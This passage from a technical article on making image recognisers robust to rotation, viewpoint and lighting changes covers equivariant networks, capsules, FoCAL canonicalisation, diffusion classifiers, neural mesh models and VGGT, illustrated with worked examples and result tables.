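| Bright half on top | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bright half on the right | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Turning the picture moves the four responses along by one place but does not change their values. This is equivariance, which Cohen and Welling write as

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a layer of the network, $T$ turns the picture $x$, and $T'$ is the matching change in the responses. Pooling keeps only the largest response and discards the order of the responses. It gives 2 for both pictures, so the result is invariant to the turn.

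Filters in later layers have weights for all four orientations of the previous layer. Turning such a filter by 90 degrees rotates its weights and shifts them to the next orientation, so each layer stays equivariant, and the network pools at the end. Equivariance is guaranteed for any weights and any image, whereas ordinary networks have to learn each pose from similar examples.

Cohen and Welling tested the design on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of them, and a four-orientation network with about as many weights misclassified 2.28%. A version that pooled over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%. Early pooling preserves the presence of an edge but discards its orientation, so later layers cannot easily distinguish a corner from two parallel strokes.

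The guarantee covers only quarter turns, and the network still has to learn the angles in between. Developers can add more orientations, but memory and computing time grow with their number (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*). The invariance can also cause errors, since a network that ignores half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies the design to microscope images of tissue, which suit it better because they have no natural top.

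### Why there is no such guarantee for a solid object

The guarantee depends on a rule for computing the rotated picture from the original. For a rotation in the image plane, the rule is to move the pixels. No such rule exists for turning a solid object, because the picture does not show the object's hidden side.

A photograph of the front of a bus could be identical to a photograph of a life-size cardboard print of that front. After a turn of 90 degrees, the bus shows a long side with windows and the print shows a thin edge. A rule that receives only the pixels cannot produce both results, because its input is the same in both cases. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (Howell, Klee and colleagues, 2023) therefore imposes exact equivariance on the step from picture to three-dimensional features only for rotations in the image plane.

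A network can still learn to approximate the symmetry. In *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images*, Klee, Biza and colleagues (2022) trained a network to project a picture onto an icosahedron, a solid with 20 faces. The later layers are exactly equivariant to the solid's rotations, but the projection is learned, so the whole network is only approximately equivariant. It did better than the comparison networks at estimating pose and classifying shapes.

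Exact guarantees are possible when the input is three-dimensional, such as atom positions in a molecule. Even there, Lippmann and Hamprecht find conflicting evidence on whether building in symmetry helps. Networks with built-in symmetry run less efficiently on ordinary hardware and can be hard to tune, and the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structure, left out rotational symmetry to keep the design simple. Some studies suggest that exact symmetry limits models as data grows, while others found that it makes accuracy improve faster with more data. Little of this work concerns photographs.

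### Capsule networks

Capsule networks were a more ambitious attempt to handle changes of viewpoint. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton replaced single units with capsules that each output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and orientation. Capsules for parts send predictions to capsules for whole objects, and a routing procedure strengthens the connections whose predictions agree. A wheel and a window would support "bus" only if they implied the same position for it. Turning the bus should change the vectors' directions but not their lengths.

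*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) tested 121 versions of capsule networks and found that rotating, stretching or shifting the picture changed the lengths of the capsules' outputs. The routing between capsules was almost the same for every picture, so the network was not assembling different objects from different parts. Many capsules also stopped responding during training. In one network with five layers of capsules, 63% of those in the fourth layer were inactive. A capsule whose weights and output are both near zero cannot recover, because the training signal for each shrinks with the other.

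Capsule networks are not a practical remedy for systems that recognise ordinary photographs. The best one that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the literature scored 60.07% on ImageNet, when the best other networks scored about 90%. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) found that the routing could reduce robustness and that a simple convolutional network did better. Research continues, but *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) acknowledges that earlier capsule networks struggled with backgrounds and texture.

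### Choosing the version with the lowest energy

Canonicalisation works with any recogniser. It needs a set of transformations $T$, such as the four quarter turns, and an energy $E$, a number that should be low for typical pictures. The program applies every transformation to the input $x$ and keeps the one that gives the lowest energy:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in T} E(t(x))$$

The recogniser then names $t^*(x)$. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) attributes this version of the method to Kaba and colleagues.

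The answer is the same for every rotated copy, and the proof is short. Let $s$ be any of the four rotations. The candidates for $x$ are the pictures $t(x)$, and those for the copy $s(x)$ are the pictures $t(s(x))$. Following $s$ with each of the four rotations gives all four rotations again, in a different order, so

$$\{\,t(s(x)) : t \in T\,\} = \{\,t(x) : t \in T\,\}$$

Both inputs lead to the same four pictures. Because the energy depends only on the picture, the same picture has the lowest energy in both cases, and the recogniser gives the same answer.

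Suppose a photograph of a bus has an energy of 2.1 when upright, 5.0 after one quarter-turn clockwise, 3.4 upside down and 4.8 after three quarter-turns. The table shows the energies the program finds for two copies.

| Input | No further turn | 90° clockwise | 180° | 270° clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus after a quarter turn clockwise | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Bus upside down | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

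The program turns the first copy by 270 degrees and the second by 180, and the recogniser receives the upright bus both times.

The proof assumes a single lowest energy. If two different pictures tie, a rule such as "keep the first one found" may choose different pictures for different copies. Near-ties are more common. If the upright bus had an energy of 2.10 and the upside-down one 2.11, a little camera noise could reverse the order and turn the recogniser's input upside down. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe proofs that no method of choosing a standard pose can avoid all such jumps.

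*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) avoids them by letting each output of the network use its own version of the picture. In a recogniser, every label, including those for absent objects, would then get the version that suits it best, which could increase false recognition.

### FoCAL

Earlier methods trained the energy for one dataset and one kind of transformation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead takes it from models already trained on internet photographs. Its method, FoCAL, generates candidate versions of the image, ranks them by energy and passes the best one to an unchanged recogniser. The paper compares this process to mental rotation, which may be why people take longer to recognise rotated objects.

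FoCAL handles rotation and colour by editing the picture. For viewpoint, it uses TRELLIS, a generator that builds a three-dimensional model from a single picture, and renders that model from up to 60 directions.

The energy has two parts. The first uses CLIP's similarity $z_c$ between the picture and the name of each category $c$:

$$E_{\text{CLIP}} = \alpha \, \operatorname{mean}_c z_c - \beta \, \max_c z_c$$

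Most of the tests used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A clear view with similarities of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10 to three names has an energy of 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. An unclear view with similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 has an energy of 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. The energy is low when one name stands out.

The second part comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. FoCAL adds random noise to a candidate, has the generator predict that noise, and measures the squared error. The error should be smaller for pictures that resemble the generator's training images. In a test on rotated pictures, CLIP's energy alone identified the right orientation 68.9% of the time, the generator's alone 82.7%, and a weighted sum of the two 89.5%.

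FoCAL can test each of eight rotations, but it can't test every colour shift, which has two continuous settings, or every camera position, which has six. For these it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far. It uses the model to predict the energy of untested settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the setting with the largest expected improvement and updates the model. This usually finds a good candidate in 50 to 100 evaluations, and the colour tests needed only 35. The search can still miss the best candidate, because the energy may have several low points as the transformation varies. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) describes this problem.

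### Results for rotation and lighting

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with the pictures either upright or turned at random to one of eight angles. The last column shows the accuracy if the program were always given the correct angle.

| Recogniser | Upright, alone | Upright, with FoCAL | Turned, alone | Turned, with FoCAL | Turned, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
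| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL improves recognition of turned pictures but worsens recognition of upright ones, because it sometimes turns a picture that was already upright. For ResNet-50, it gains 13.4 points on turned pictures and loses 8.9 on upright ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the pictures come from the turned set. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. A check that skips upright pictures would reduce the loss. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues told upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy by comparing each picture's energy with its energies after a quarter turn either way.

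Where retraining is possible, it may work as well as FoCAL. A small network trained on rotated CIFAR-10 images scored 72% on rotated images, compared with 72.1% for FoCAL without that training and 73.2% for the two combined.

To test lighting changes, the researchers altered the colour balance or contrast of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 pictures. FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average for colour and 4.1 for contrast, with gains of nearly 15 and 12 points for the largest changes. These edits do not move shadows, so the results do not show that FoCAL handles a lamp in a new position. In pairs of day and night street scenes, CLIP's energy was lower for the day version 91% of the time, but this test did not measure recognition.

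FoCAL also looks for typical colours, which may not be the true ones. On a standard test of colour correction, its median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a specialised method. Such errors could matter when colour distinguishes one object from another.

### Results for viewpoint

The researchers tested the effect of viewpoint on 14,789 three-dimensional models, using a version of CLIP adapted to pictures without a background. They ranked each object's views by the probability that the recogniser assigned to the correct name. On the lowest-ranked views, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%.

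Much of that gain comes from changing the view at all, because the recogniser did worst on these views and almost any other would be better. Picking one of the 60 generated views at random already gave 56.2% accuracy on the worst views. Choosing the view by its energy made more difference across all levels of difficulty, where FoCAL averaged 79.5% and a random generated view averaged 67.8%.

The test on real videos, for which the researchers selected frames where the recogniser gave the correct label a low probability, has the same problem.

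| Picture given to the recogniser | Right name below 0.3 | Right name below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Frame rotated at random in the image plane | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| Generated view from one fixed angle | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| View chosen by FoCAL | 49.5% | 55.3% |

Rotating a frame at random adds no information about the object, yet it produced about three-quarters of FoCAL's gain in the first column. Some of these frames were probably close to being recognised, so almost any change could correct the error. Singhal and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and suggest that rotating a picture taken from steeply above may resemble moving the camera around the object. Choosing the view by energy added only 3.6 and 1.9 points over a generated view from a fixed angle.

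### Where canonicalisation fails

The proof assumes that the program can undo the transformation. A photograph of a bus from above does not show the windows, so TRELLIS has to generate them. From a photograph of the front, it may generate a different bus. The two photographs then lead to different candidates and may get different labels, which is why Singhal and colleagues describe FoCAL as only approximately invariant to viewpoint. Lighting can cause the same problem, because no adjustment can recover detail from a shadow that the camera recorded as solid black.

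Invariant answers can still be wrong. If the upside-down bus had an energy of 1.9, the program would turn all four copies upside down, and the recogniser could give them all the same wrong label.

Canonicalisation also takes time. With eight rotations and five steps of the image generator, FoCAL needs about 56 times as much computation as recognising the picture once. Its unoptimised code took about half a second per picture for eight rotations without the generator, 5.2 seconds for colour and 13.3 seconds for viewpoint. Running the candidates in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

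For false recognition, the main danger is that the generated view contains an object that wasn't in the original image. CLIP's energy is low when a picture strongly resembles one known category, so choosing the candidate with the lowest energy partly means choosing the most object-like one. The search for fooling images works in much the same way, though FoCAL's candidates are more limited. Given wood grain that slightly resembles a face, the generator might produce a head, and the view that shows the head best might have the lowest energy.

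Suppose each generated view of an empty scene has a 1% chance of looking convincingly like some object. If 60 views were independent, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45%. Views of the same scene resemble one another, so the real increase would be smaller. The viewpoint tests cannot measure this increase, because every picture in them contained an object.

A developer should therefore repeat the tests for false recognition on the whole system, including the generator. The developer should also retest the threshold for refusing to answer, because a generated view can look typical even when the original was unfamiliar. Keeping the original picture is also worthwhile, so that a person can check whether the object was in it.

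A robot can avoid some of this invention by moving its camera around an object to record the hidden side. Singhal and colleagues tested camera movement in eight virtual scenes, using the energy to choose the camera's position and angle. The camera tended to settle on upright views of prominent objects, though it sometimes failed.

### Converting a robot's view to the one used in training

FoCAL searches for a suitable view, but a robot's developer often knows that the right view is the one from the camera's position during training. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) converts the robot's current images to that view before passing them to the model that controls the arm. A separate network, LVSM, receives the images and the current and training camera positions, and generates the images that the training cameras would have recorded. It produces two views from two images in about 37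 milliseconds, which is fast enough to control the arm.

The researchers moved the main camera in a simulator by up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees. The table shows the success rate of the control model π0.5.

| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| Further training on varied views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| AnyCamVLA | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

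AnyCamVLA did best at every distance without changing the control model. Success was even more sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist, and moving it by 3 centimetres could halve the success rate. With the wrist camera moved, π0.5 averaged 28.6% on the longest tasks without the correction and 88.6% with it.

The correction depends on how well LVSM generates the view. Before the simulator tests, Heo and colleagues trained LVSM further on images of 491 simulated scenes. With the main camera moved, success on the longest tasks was 49.0% without correction. Correcting the view with LVSM lowered this to 33.2% without the extra training and raised it to 88.6% with it.

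The original LVSM was good enough on a real arm. Heo and colleagues moved one of two cameras and ran four tasks ten times each, and the corrected model did about as well as it had from the training position. Because the other camera stayed in place, LVSM could use a second view of the scene, which FoCAL lacks when it starts from a single photograph. They warn that the method can fail with only one distant camera or when objects hide much of the scene. They measured whether the arm completed its tasks and did not test whether a recogniser named the objects correctly.

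## Recognisers that model the image or the three-dimensional object

FoCAL and AnyCamVLA change the picture without changing the recogniser, but a developer can also choose a different kind of recogniser. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the labels, so if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, it may learn to identify cows by the grass. A generative classifier measures how well each label explains the whole picture. Other systems store a three-dimensional model of each kind of object, or learn how several views of one scene fit together.

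### Choosing the label that best explains the picture

An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the picture $x$. A generative classifier estimates $p(x \mid y)$, which is how probable the picture would be if the label were right, and combines it with $p(y)$, which is how common the label is. By Bayes' rule, the most probable label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big]$$

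Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which draw a picture to fit a text or a label, can supply the first term. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such generators into classifiers without further training. Like FoCAL, their program has the generator predict random noise $\epsilon$ added to the picture, but it makes one prediction for each label. The right label should help the prediction, so a small error means a high likelihood:

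$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) \rVert^2 + C$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with an amount of noise set by $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction, and $C$ is the same for every label.

Suppose a classifier with three labels uses two noise samples on a photograph of a school bus. The last two columns show the resulting probabilities, first when all three labels are equally common, and then at a fire station where 80% of the vehicles are fire trucks and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%.

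| Label | Error, first noise | Error, second noise | Average | Probability, equally common | Probability, fire station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Fire truck | 4.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Snowplough | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The second noise sample raises every error by about 2, which is more than the gap between the bus and the fire truck. If the program tested "school bus" only with the second sample and "fire truck" only with the first, it would choose "fire truck", with an error of 4.2 against 4.9 for "school bus". Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every label.

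### Fewer shortcuts

The grass behind the cow is a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the label in training but does not define it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds of classifier on five datasets and tested them on examples where shortcuts fail. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water, and the hard test pictures show them in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person is blond, and very few of the pictures show blond men. The Camelyon test slides show tissue from a hospital that supplied no training slides, the FMoW test set has satellite images from a different period than the training images, and CivilComments consists of text.

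| Dataset | Usual examples, ordinary | Usual examples, generative | Hard examples, ordinary | Hard examples, best remedy for ordinary classifiers | Hard examples, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
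| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on the hard examples in every dataset, but its lead on CelebA was negligible, and on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points on the usual examples.

Its image network was also much larger, with 395 million weights against 26 million for ResNet-50. Larger ResNets did not close the gap, though even the largest was far smaller than the generator. The comparison on the text dataset is cleaner because the networks had the same design and number of weights. A network scored 35.7% on the hard comments when it learned to predict the label from the text, and 61.4% when it learned to predict the text from the label.

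The Waterbirds result depends partly on an image compressor that had already been trained on other images. When the researchers replaced it with a simple method fitted to each dataset, accuracy on the hard pictures fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly double the best ordinary result. On Camelyon, the replacement did slightly better than the original.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what happens late in training. Once an ordinary classifier can identify most cows from the grass around them, its loss on those pictures is close to zero, so they hardly change its weights any more. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the picture, including the cow.

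They also studied linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method. For features that vary independently within each class, it weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Suppose the true feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or 89. Now suppose a shortcut feature is +1 for 90% of the first class and −1 for the rest, with the proportions reversed in the second class. Its averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36. Its weight is therefore 1.6 / 0.36, or 4.4, so the shortcut has little effect on the classification.

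If the standard deviation of the true feature rises to 0.6, its weight drops to 5.6, and the shortcut counts for almost as much. In the researchers' simulations, the generative method then did worse than an ordinary one on both usual and hard examples. This gives reason to doubt generative classifiers on unusual views, because an object's outline changes greatly as it turns, while its colour may hardly change. The classifier could therefore favour colour even when shape defines the object.

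### Shape bias and unusual views

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three image generators into classifiers and tested them on the pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Google's Parti 92%, all close to the human level.

To find out why, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with the kind of noise that diffusion models use. The last column gives its average accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures.

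| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Noise probably raises shape bias because it hides fine texture more than outlines. The full increase from 21% to 78% also required noise in the test pictures, and it lowered accuracy by 13 points. A classifier therefore need not be generative to have a high shape bias, and a high shape bias does not guarantee better recognition. But noise cannot fully explain the shape bias of generative classifiers, because Parti does not generate pictures by removing noise. Imagen's input size of 64 by 64 pixels may also have raised its score, since shrinking a picture removes fine texture too.

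On the same 17 sets, Imagen averaged 71% and Stable Diffusion 69%, while ViT-22B, a very large ordinary classifier, reached 80%. All three generative classifiers were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures. The generators also struggled when asked to draw an upside-down dog. If a generator gives upside-down dogs a low probability, the label "dog" will be a poor explanation of a photograph of one, so missing views can harm generative classifiers too.

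In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues built a classifier from an image generator trained only on ImageNet and compared it with seven ordinary networks trained on the same images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the classifier scored 30.2% and the best ordinary network scored 20.8%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, the classifier scored 33.9% and the best ordinary network scored 39.9%. The researchers note that ImageNet-A consists of pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong, which may favour a classifier that makes different errors.

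### The computation, and pictures with no object

A diffusion classifier runs the generator for every label and every noise sample. To classify a picture of a pet as one of 37 breeds, the 2023 program tried each breed 25 times, kept the best five and tried each of those another 225 times. That makes 37 × 25 + 5 × 225 = 2,050 runs, which took 18 seconds on one graphics card. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, one picture took about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, classifying 100,000 pictures a day would require more than 1,100 cards running continuously.

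*Just Leaf It* (2024) reports speeding up diffusion-based classifiers by roughly 60%, at similar accuracy, by ruling out whole groups of labels early. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) proposes a different method that it describes as practically efficient. In 2025, Li and colleagues still called the amount of computation diffusion-based classifiers need impractically high. Another way to reduce computation is to have an ordinary classifier pick a few likely labels and use the generator only to choose among them.

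None of these experiments measured false recognition on pictures without an object. The formula alone does not prevent false recognition, because it only compares labels with one another. Errors of 14.0, 15.2 and 16.0 give the same probabilities as errors of 4.0, 5.2 and 6.0. Softmax can likewise give three bad matches the same probabilities as three good ones.

A developer could reject pictures whose denoising error is too high under every label. But the error depends heavily on the noise sample, so the program would need many samples for a stable estimate. A blank wall might also be easy to denoise under any label, and the program would then accept it as a known object. When Jaini and colleagues had generators redraw a rock in which people see a face, the generators put a face in the same place and pose. The researchers regard this as a sign that generators capture human illusions. Developers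 who want to prevent false alarms therefore have reason to test such a model on rocks and wood grain before relying on it.

### Analysis by synthesis

A diffusion classifier does not state how the object is turned or where the lamp is. Analysis by synthesis, also known as inverse graphics, estimates both along with the object:

1. Propose an object $o$, a pose $v$ and a light $\ell$.
2. Render a picture $R(o, v, \ell)$ of them.
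3. Measure the difference from the photograph $x$.
4. Adjust the pose and the light to reduce the difference, and repeat from step 2.
5. Do the same for other objects, and keep the one that fits best.

In the simplest version, the program looks for

$$\min_{o,\,v,\,\ell} \lVert x - R(o, v, \ell) \rVert^2$$

The idea goes back at least to Larry Roberts's 1963 work on scenes of blocks, according to *Thinking in Blender* (2026). It is appealing for unusual views because the program can turn its model of a bus on its side instead of needing new training pictures of overturned buses.

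A flat card facing a lamp illustrates the method and its main weakness. In the photograph, the card's brightness is 0.2. The program starts with a white card that reflects 80% of the light at a distance of 1 from the lamp, but the rendered card is too bright, at 0.8. Doubling the distance divides the brightness by four, to 0.2, which matches the photograph exactly. But a grey card that reflects 20% at a distance of 1 matches equally well. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026) notes that many different scenes can produce the same image, so its method generates several candidates.

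The search can also get stuck when the rendered bus faces the wrong way, because a small turn may increase the pixel difference even when a large turn would remove it.

Recent systems use the approach to reconstruct scenes more than to name objects. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) recovers each object's shape, pose and material, as well as the light, from a single image. It detects objects first, so any object the detector misses never reaches the renderer. In *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model writes a program that draws the scene, then inspects the result and edits the program. If the model mistakes wood grain for a face, it might draw a face and then accept the drawing as a good match.

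### Neural mesh models

Neural mesh models make the search easier by comparing a network's internal features instead of pixels. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) stores a feature vector at each of about 1,100 points on a simple three-dimensional shape, such as a box the size of a car. Training makes the features of a front tyre differ from those of a back tyre, but makes each tyre's features similar across cars of different colours and designs.

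To find the pose of a car in a photograph, NeMo compares the photograph's features with those of the stored model in 144 poses. It then adjusts the best pose in small steps. Where an object such as a lamp post hides part of the car, a separate background model can account for the features there, so they do not distort the estimate.

The table shows how often the estimated pose was within 30 degrees of the true pose, for 12 categories of object with other things pasted over them. The StarMap method first locates a few key points on the object.

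| Share of object hidden | ResNet-50 | StarMap | NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| 20–40% | 73.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| 40–60% | 58.4% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| 60–80% | 43.1% | 22.9% | 47.1% |

NeMo's advantage was much larger for views missing from training. After training on cars seen from the front and rear, it estimated the pose of cars seen from the side to within 30 degrees in 97.0% of cases, compared with 77.6% for StarMap and 55.3% for a ResNet-50. It did as well on only some of the other categories. All the methods were given the object's position and size in the picture, and NeMo used a separate network for each category, so these results concern the pose of objects whose category is already known. NeMo took about eight seconds per estimate.

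### From pose to name

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, extended the idea to naming. NOVUM has one network for all categories and about 1,100 stored features for each. For every position $i$ in the picture, it takes the best match between the picture's feature $f_i$ and either the category's features $C_k$ or a shared set of background features $\beta_n$. The score for category $y$ is the sum

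$$S_y = \sum_i \max\Big\{ \max_{k \in y} f_i \cdot C_k,\; \max_n f_i \cdot \beta_n \Big\}$$

Suppose a picture has three positions, and a tree hides the object at the third.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match with bus features | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 |
| Best match with car features | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Best match with background | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |

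The hidden position adds 0.7 to both scores, so it does not lower the bus's score relative to the other. Jesslen and colleagues compared NOVUM with four ordinary networks, which were also trained on pose labels.

| Test | Best ordinary network | NOVUM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 20–40% hidden | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| 40–60% hidden | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| 60–80% hidden | 50.9% | 59.2% |
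| Artificial distortions | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| Photographs with unusual pose, shape, setting, texture or weather | 64.2% | 85.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to unusual views. It averages five kinds of change, though Jesslen and colleagues report that NOVUM led on all of them. On the same photographs, NOVUM estimated the pose to within 30 degrees only 52.9% of the time, barely more than a ResNet-50 (51.8%). NOVUM's advantage in naming objects therefore does not depend on getting the pose right.

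NOVUM does not use the geometry when it names an object. It checks whether the picture contains, for example, bus-like parts, but not whether they are in the right places, so a tester should include shuffled pictures. The geometry does help during training. Accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects was 44.0% with a single feature per category, 59.2% with features spread over a box, and 59.0% with features spread over a sphere, so the exact shape hardly matters as long as different parts get different features.

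A developer could use the background features to test for false recognition. On a blank wall, every position should match the background best, so all categories would tie. The developer could set the recogniser to return no category when too few positions match an object. Jesslen and colleagues did not try this, and it might fail on an unfamiliar wall that matches the stored backgrounds poorly.

NOVUM is fast, taking about 0.01 seconds to name an object, but the tests covered at most 12 categories, and training requires the pose of the object in every picture. Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that can adjust the object's shape as well as its pose. In *DINeMo*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without pose labels by using a large vision network to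 match parts across pictures. For cars, this closed 67.3% of the gap in pose estimation between earlier methods that used few or no labels and fully labelled training.

Two other successors extend what the models can do. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) combines finding objects with estimating their pose. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) replaces NOVUM's thousands of features with a smaller set that is easier to interpret.

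### Learning from several views of a scene

In multi-view learning, a network receives several pictures of one scene and learns to predict how far away each visible surface is and where each camera was. It needs no stored model of any object. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa tested whether such networks compare shapes as well as people do.

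Each trial has three images. Two show the same object from different viewpoints and the third shows a different object, and the task is to find the odd one out. The objects include familiar things, such as chairs and cars, and abstract shapes without names. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online. The main network, VGGT, was not trained on the task.

VGGT's answer comes from its confidence about depth. During training, it predicts a depth for each pixel and a precision $s$, which should be high where the depth is reliable. Leaving out a term for smoothness, the loss for a pixel with depth error $e$ is

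$$s\,e - \alpha \ln s$$

The first part of the loss penalises high precision where the error is large, and the second penalises low precision everywhere. The slope with respect to $s$ is $e - \alpha/s$, so the loss is smallest at $s = \alpha/e$. With $\alpha = 1$, the best precision is 10 for an error of 0.1 and 2 for an error of 0.5.

Two views of the same object help VGGT work out depth, because it can match points between them. Views of different objects do not match, so the precision of its depth estimates should be lower. Bonnen and colleagues give VGGT the three possible pairs of images and average the precision over the pixels of each pair. The odd one out is the image whose two pairs have the lowest average score. For example, if A and A′ score 8, A and B score 5, and A′ and B score 4, the averages are 6.5 for A, 6 for A′ and 4.5 for B, so B is the odd one out.

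The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect performance 100%. The last column shows the scores converted back to the share of correct answers in a three-choice task.

| | Normalised accuracy | Correct answers, three choices |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| People | 78.9% | 85.9% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 52.3% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant across 21 sets of trials. The reported test implies a 95% interval from about 1 point in people's favour to about 9 points in VGGT's favour. VGGT is therefore unlikely to be much worse than people on these objects.

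VGGT also tended to be less certain on trials where people made mistakes. In the example above, its margin is 8 minus the average of 5 and 4, or 3.5. When the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin, people's accuracy rose from 63.0% in the lowest group to 92.5% in the highest. The correlation across groups was 0.83, but averaging within groups hides most of the variation, so the margin may predict individual trials much less accurately.

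### The training task or the scale

VGGT starts from DINOv2-Large features, so the gap of 54.5 points shows how much its later stages add, but the two models differ in several ways at once. VGGT has many more layers, was trained further on large collections of scenes, and processes both images of a pair together. The researchers also read the answers differently. For DINOv2, they compared the features of separately processed images, which may miss information that a trained readout could use.

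Size alone probably does not explain VGGT's accuracy, because DINOv2-giant has about as many weights and reached only about half of people's accuracy. The multi-view task is not sufficient either, since three other multi-view networks, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, were less accurate than people. These results support an explanation that combines a suitable training task, enough data and a suitable network.

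The product-matching experiment by Zhao and colleagues better isolates the effect of the training task, because predicting an unseen view helped V-JEPA 2 even when the data sources and number of updates were kept the same. A convincing test for VGGT would be to train identical networks on the same scenes, one to predict depth and camera positions and another to predict object names, and to repeat this at several sizes. The multi-view task also needs training images with known depths and camera positions, which ordinary captioned photographs lack.

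### Matching a shape is easier than naming it

VGGT does not output names, and the three-image task differs from naming. Finding the odd one out among three pictures of chairs requires a network to detect what distinguishes one chair from another, whereas naming a chair it has never seen requires it to ignore those differences. The three-image task also always supplies two views of the same object, while someone testing a recogniser on a turned stretcher often has only one photograph.

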